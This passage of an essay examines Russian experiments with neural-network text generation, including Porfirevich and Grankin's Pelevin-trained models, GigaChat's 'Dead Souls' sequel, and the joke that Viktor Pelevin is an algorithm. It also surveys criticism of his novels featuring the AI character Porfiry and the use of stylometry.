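The site was free, so generating fifty continuations of each prompt would mainly have taken time. It would have reduced the margin of error on a success rate near 50% to about 14 percentage points. The experiment also needed a scoring rule, such as the share of clauses built on an infinitive, and a comparison with poems that use ordinary verbs. Russian writers often use infinitives in phrases such as "one must write", and one of the five infinitives in the longer continuation of "February" is of this kind.

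The choice of program also mattered. Grankin's medium model was much worse at predicting poetry than at predicting the classics. His poetry bot might have been a better subject than the website, if it was still running.

Despite these limits, the experiment shows that Porfirevich could extend a grammatical pattern from a few lines of text, although Grankin had trained it mostly on books, with no instruction in grammar or poetics. It clearly did so in its continuations of Kibirov and "Definition of Poetry", and one clear success is enough to prove that a result is possible. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model could not do something, particularly after one or two attempts.

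Porfirevich's failures are an even poorer guide to the models of 2026. The program dates from GPT-2's first year, and its users could only supply an opening and hope that it would continue the pattern. A user of a current system can describe the pattern, for example by asking for twelve lines without a verb, and then point out any mistakes and have them corrected. In *Mirror, Mirror, GPT, Tell Me…*, Maria Chernyak and Svetlana Morozova had ChatGPT-4o write texts in various genres based on Pushkin's novel *Dubrovsky*. They found that it could follow the conventions of genre and style, but had reservations about the artistic depth and ambiguity of the results. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model too, since OpenAI released it in 2024.

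## Can a neural network write like Pelevin, and why do people joke that he is one?

Grankin trained separate small and medium versions of his model on Pelevin's books. The small one reached a perplexity of 44.6 after five passes through the books, and the medium one reached 33.4 after three. Lower perplexity means less uncertainty about the next token. Grankin's notes include no samples of either model's writing, so the only evidence of how well the experiment went is these scores, which are a poor measure of style.

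### A short shelf of books

Grankin's notes don't give the size of the Pelevin collection. A rough estimate is 10 million characters, or a little over 2 million tokens, based on the fifteen or so novels Pelevin had published by 2019, at some 650,000 characters each. The medium model therefore has around 160 parameters per token.

A model with that much spare capacity can memorise its training text. On the second pass the sentences repeat, so the model can improve its predictions by memorising that "Cho" follows "Marukha", without learning anything about how Pelevin builds a sentence. The risk of this overfitting is probably why Grankin stopped after so few passes.

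Both scores are worse than before the models were trained on Pelevin, when the small one scored about 31 and the medium one 24. The most likely explanation is the test text. The only one Grankin names is the letters between Tolstoy and Gandhi, and a model should get worse at predicting Tolstoy's letters after several passes through Pelevin's writing. In that case, a higher perplexity might even be a good sign. But Grankin may have tested the models on pages of Pelevin he had held back from training. The scores would then measure how well each model predicted unseen Pelevin, though he gives no score on those pages from before the training to compare them with.

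Much of Pelevin's humour depends on unexpected words, which raise a model's loss even on an ideal test text. In *Inflation of a Name*, the critic Vladimir Vinnikov (2026) quotes a well-known aphorism that the world is ruled not by a secret *lozha* (a Masonic lodge) but by an obvious *lazha* (slang for a botched job). If a model gives *lazha* a probability of one in 10,000, that token adds 9.2 to the total loss, while the average token in Grankin's medium model added 3.5. Unless the model has memorised the line, the word that makes the joke counts as one of its worst predictions.

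Raising the temperature would make unlikely words more frequent, but most unlikely words aren't jokes. In *Interrupted Dialogue* (2024), Boris Orekhov, the scholar who trained a network on hexameters, points out that AI engineers judge success by measurable criteria. Chess suits them because a win is easy to identify. Orekhov thought computers had largely mastered standardised genres by 2024 but still had noticeable trouble with fiction.

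Anyone can now ask a chatbot for a page in Pelevin's style without training a model. Many people must have done so, but well-documented trials are hard to find. A useful trial would record the model, the exact prompt and the number of pages discarded, then mix the rest with genuine Pelevin pages that the judges hadn't read.

### Pepperstein and Gogol

Pavel Pepperstein's *Trying to Wake Up* (2022) comes close to a test of this kind. It mixes his own stories with stories by a ruGPT-3 model trained on his work, without labelling which are which. *Buduščeje literatury v epochu nejrosetey* ("The Future of Literature in the Era of Neural Networks"; Arefeva, 2023) reviews it as a book with two authors, one a neural network, and discusses whether such programs will change the idea of a creator.

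The missing labels stop readers from marking a story down because a machine wrote it, and make it possible to measure how well people can tell the machine's stories from Pepperstein's. A reader who sorted twenty stories by tossing a coin would have a 2% chance of getting fifteen or more right, so a score like that would suggest an ability to recognise Pepperstein. But a book, like Porfirevich's public gallery, leaves out the failures. Pepperstein's writing is also dreamlike and psychedelic, so a sudden change of subject, the usual failing of models from that period, could pass for his style.

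Pelevin would be harder to imitate at full length. In *The Third Rome*, Vladimir Sabourin (2024) describes Pelevin's usual endings as Tarantino-like, with suspense and reversals until the end. A reversal works only if the writer has prepared it, often hundreds of pages earlier, and Grankin's model could process only a few pages at a time.

On 5 October 2026 the Russian bank Sber put on sale a whole book written by its model GigaChat, *Dead Souls. Second Volume. Rebirth*. Gogol had burned the manuscript of his own second volume in February 1852. The work took more than a year, according to *Novel Written by GigaChat Goes on Sale* (2026), an advertisement in the Nizhny Novgorod outlet V Gorode N. Besides Gogol, the training material included Pushkin, Dostoevsky and Turgenev, philosophy, biblical texts and paintings that Gogol had admired. GigaChat also produced 21 illustrations in the style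 of Alexander Agin, who drew scenes from the first volume in Gogol's lifetime.

Sber's team chose better criteria than perplexity for judging an imitation. Keizerova reports that specialists assessed the text on eleven parameters, including variety of vocabulary, syntax, the grotesque, comic dialogue and the presence of Gogol's intrusive narrator. She gives no scores and leaves time and public debate to decide whether the imitation succeeded. Outside readers would be better judges, because the people who chose the parameters also had a book to sell.

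Several chapters of Gogol's own second volume survive in draft. GigaChat's training texts included Gogol's drafts, presumably these among them. If the team had left these chapters out, comparing GigaChat's version with Gogol's would have been an excellent test.

The advertisement calls the novel the first work by artificial intelligence in the style of a classic of world literature. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as a work, because by 2023 Porfirevich had written a one-paragraph continuation of the first volume of *Dead Souls* for Tsvigun and Chernyakov. The writer Vladislav Otroshenko, who supervised the project, was more modest. He told Alexander Mironov (2026), in *GigaChat Was Trained on Gogol's Texts and Letters*, that the team had to feed in everything Gogol wrote, though not "like firewood into a stove". The team did not expect the machine to surpass Gogol.

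### From a pseudonym to a program

People were inventing stories about Pelevin long before computers could write readable fiction. E. Pronina wrote in *The Fractal Logic of Viktor Pelevin* (2003) that no other writer of the time had attracted so many legends. Readers wanted to know where he had gone, why he was silent, what he looked like and why he wore dark glasses. The Short Story Project's *Viktor Pelevin* mentions speculation on Russian websites that he is a group of writers sharing a pseudonym.

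In September 2021, photographs appeared online of a man in dark glasses signing books in Moscow. Pelevin had not appeared in public for twenty years, and many people suspected the man was a hired actor, as Russian Life's *Pelevin Perplexes* (2021) reported.

These rumours are about which person wrote the books or turned up to sign them, while the joke about an algorithm is that no person wrote them. In 2025, Gateway to Russia's *Why is Viktor Pelevin Russia's MAIN writer today?* mentioned recurring rumours that he does not exist and that "ghostwriters or even AI" write for him. It is unclear who made the joke first, but this wording suggests that it grew out of the older gossip about ghostwriters.

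Pelevin's absence from public life makes the joke easy. According to Gateway to Russia, he stopped appearing in public in the early 2000s, then gave interviews only by email, and finally gave none. Most readers now know him only through text, as they would a chatbot. The novelist Zakhar Prilepin has a more ordinary explanation for the seclusion. In Vechernyaya Moskva's *Prilepin Explained Why Pelevin Lives as a Recluse*, he says Pelevin takes criticism badly and closely follows what people say about him.

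Pelevin's books also come out with machine-like regularity, one almost every year since 2003, usually in late summer or early autumn. *Journey to Eleusis* (2023) and *Return of Bluebeard* (2026) are both 480 pages long, though this probably has more to do with how printers fold paper, since 480 pages make exactly fifteen sections of 32. A 480-page novel a year works out to about a page and a third a day, a pace many human novelists manage.

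Pelevin's name is on the cover of *iPhuck 10*, but within the story its author is a program, Porfiry, which finishes a book of the same title. Dinu asks whose novel is the original and whose is the copy. By 2017, then, Pelevin himself had supplied most of the joke that he is a neural network. Yet the critic Galina Yuzefovich, whom Dinu quotes, read the novel as Pelevin's "intimate intellectual diary", a record of what had occupied him over the past year.

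The idea of a machine-written bestseller has also become less far-fetched. Moscow 24 reported in *The Popularity of AI Works Does Not Threaten Great Literature* (July 2026) that demand for AI-generated books in Russia had overtaken demand for traditional literature. The philologist it cited, Zharinov, did not think serious writing was in danger.

### The charge of formula

Calling a writer an algorithm can also be a complaint that his books are repetitive. Critics were saying this about Pelevin well before he began publishing a book a year. In 1997 Sergei Kornev called him an obsessive ideologue who pressed the same moral and metaphysical theory on the reader in every line. Kornev was comparing him with Tolstoy and Chernyshevsky, so the description wasn't entirely an insult.

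Another reviewer had praised Pelevin as a writer people read for his way of looking at the world. Vinnikov replies that this way of looking hasn't changed since *The Life of Insects* (1993). He says Pelevin still breaks the accepted links between cause and effect and shows reality as a set of copies without originals, but the method has become routine and no longer leads to artistic discoveries. In *Return of Bluebeard*, Pelevin applies it to Jeffrey Epstein's island and the theory of parallel universes, and Vinnikov finds the combination unconvincing.

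Vinnikov concedes that the method has become second nature to a certain circle of readers, who probably guarantee print runs of at least 40,000. Gateway to Russia puts the first printing of a new Pelevin book at 100,000. Readers may buy a formula because they like it, so sales on this scale don't refute the charge.

The best evidence against the joke comes from Sabourin, a reader who was disappointed at first. He writes that critics and fans ask the same unproductive question every autumn, whether Pelevin has exhausted himself, and he asks why they forgive Stephen King a similar pace. He doesn't admire every book. Pelevin seemed to him not to know how to end *KGBT+* (2022), and its long comparison of Russian wartime censorship with Western political correctness struck him as a conceptual engine running idle.

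Even if Pelevin does work to a formula, the results vary a good deal from one year to the next. *KGBT+*, which came out eight months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, opens with a former Zen monk serving as a Japanese officer in Burma during the Second World War. The officer sees that the war will end badly for the Empire, and Sabourin considers this clearer and wiser than the irony in the rest of the novel. *Journey to Eleusis*, published a year later, impressed Sabourin enough that he made it the starting point for a larger study of Russian dystopias.

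Other scholars disagree with Vinnikov that Pelevin writes out of habit and think his work has developed. Olga Elkan's *From Irony to Sincerity* (2026) describes a "metamodernist revolution" in his prose. Bugaeva also places his later work in metamodernism, which she associates with swinging between opposites without settling on either. Gateway to Russia also describes a change of style, from something like literary stand-up to a mixture of philosophical parable and social satire. Sofya Khagi's *Pelevin and Unfreedom* (2021) interprets the persistence of his themes differently, presenting his prose as an expression of the doubts and fears of the 1990s generation.

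Both sides may be describing the same books accurately. A writer's tone can change over thirty years while his view of the world stays the same, and readers who are tired of that view are unlikely to care much that the tone has changed.

### Porfiry becomes emperor

Pelevin brought Porfiry back in *Journey to Eleusis*, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The novel belongs to a series about a corporation that keeps the brains of rich clients alive in jars and entertains them with simulations. One simulation, ROMA-3, reproduces ancient Rome, and Porfiry is its emperor. According to Yulia Myslina's *Discourse of "Other"* (2025), the novel gives two reasons for the appointment. The first is that his name means "purple", the imperial colour. The second is that a Roman emperor is really a criminal with impunity, whose crimes are "no longer crimes but state policy", and a program that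 investigates crimes can already plan them.

Porfiry still writes, but Pelevin now describes him more like a real language model. In 2017 Porfiry relied on the best Russian prose in general. In 2023 a character identified as a fish and literary scholar says that Porfiry trained on *Crime and Punishment* and Nabokov's *Lolita*. These books explain his behaviour. His two tasks are to wash away blood and to make humanity happy, and Myslina shows how he gets them in the wrong order. Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov thinks an extraordinary man may step over an obstacle, even a human life, if his idea requires it, and Porfiry extends this principle to everyone alive.

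His plan combines Dostoevsky with Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian philosopher who wanted science to resurrect the dead. Porfiry is preparing a miraculous event that will redeem all past suffering, but only the dead can attend, so he intends to kill the living first. When an angel blocks the way, he hits it on the head with an axe, and the narrator cries out "Old woman!", recalling Raskolnikov's victim. Two novels would be a tiny training set by Grankin's standards, and a reader could take the axe as a sign of overfitting, in which a model reproduces its training text too closely.

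Myslina argues that Pelevin draws less on Dostoevsky's text than on a simplified popular idea of him. In Dostoevsky, the investigator exaggerates Raskolnikov's theory to show him how inhuman it is. Pelevin's Porfiry takes the exaggeration literally and tries to carry it out. Sabourin reads the same plot politically, as a history of Putin's Russia told through the future and the ancient past. He sees the emperor's Rome as a version of the "Third Rome", the old idea of Moscow as heir to the Roman and Byzantine empires.

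The investigator, Marcus Sorgenfrei, whose brain is in one of the jars, enters the simulation as a gladiator. Near the end he learns that he is a copy of Porfiry. The polite remark of 2017, that people have the same nature as the algorithm, becomes part of the plot. Porfiry destroys himself, and nobody else in the simulation notices.

Marcus returns in *A Sinistra* (2025), which sends him to a simulated sixteenth-century Italy. The novel includes religions created by AI and a magic textbook that he talks to as if it were GPT. He uses the textbook as a handy reference, but the plot is about a contract signed in blood and whether he can save his soul.

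### What counting words could show

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, could test parts of the joke. It usually relies on very common words such as "and", "but" and "not", because writers use them without much thought and in fairly steady proportions. In 2002 the Australian scholar John Burrows proposed a measure called Delta, which compares two texts, A and B, across n common words:

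Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here zᵢ is how many standard deviations a text's use of word i is above or below the average for the collection. Suppose "but" averages 7 occurrences per thousand words, with a standard deviation of 1. A novel with 8 scores +1 and a novel with 6 scores −1, so they differ by 2 on this word. The distance between the novels is the average of these differences over a few hundred words.

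With Pelevin's novels and many by his contemporaries, this method could help test the old rumour that a group of writers produces his books. If several people took turns, their books might form separate clusters. The method could also show whether his recent novels resemble one another more closely than his early ones did, and if they do, that would give Vinnikov some support. It would miss ideas repeated in new words, and a change of narrator can alter the counts as much as a change of author, since a good novelist gives an emperor and a rapper different voices.

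Delta would be much less useful for deciding whether a program wrote the books. A model trained on Pelevin would learn his habits with common words early, because they appear on every page, so a close match would be consistent with both Pelevin and a competent imitation. Some detectors instead flag unusually low perplexity, on the assumption that machines choose predictable words, but a novelist who repeats himself is also predictable, particularly to a model trained on his earlier novels.

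Publication dates are better evidence of whether a neural network wrote Pelevin's books. He began publishing in 1989, thirty years before GPT-2, and no language model could have written *Chapayev and Void* in 1996. The joke could be literally true only of his most recent books, where dated drafts or testimony from his editors would be more informative than counting conjunctions.
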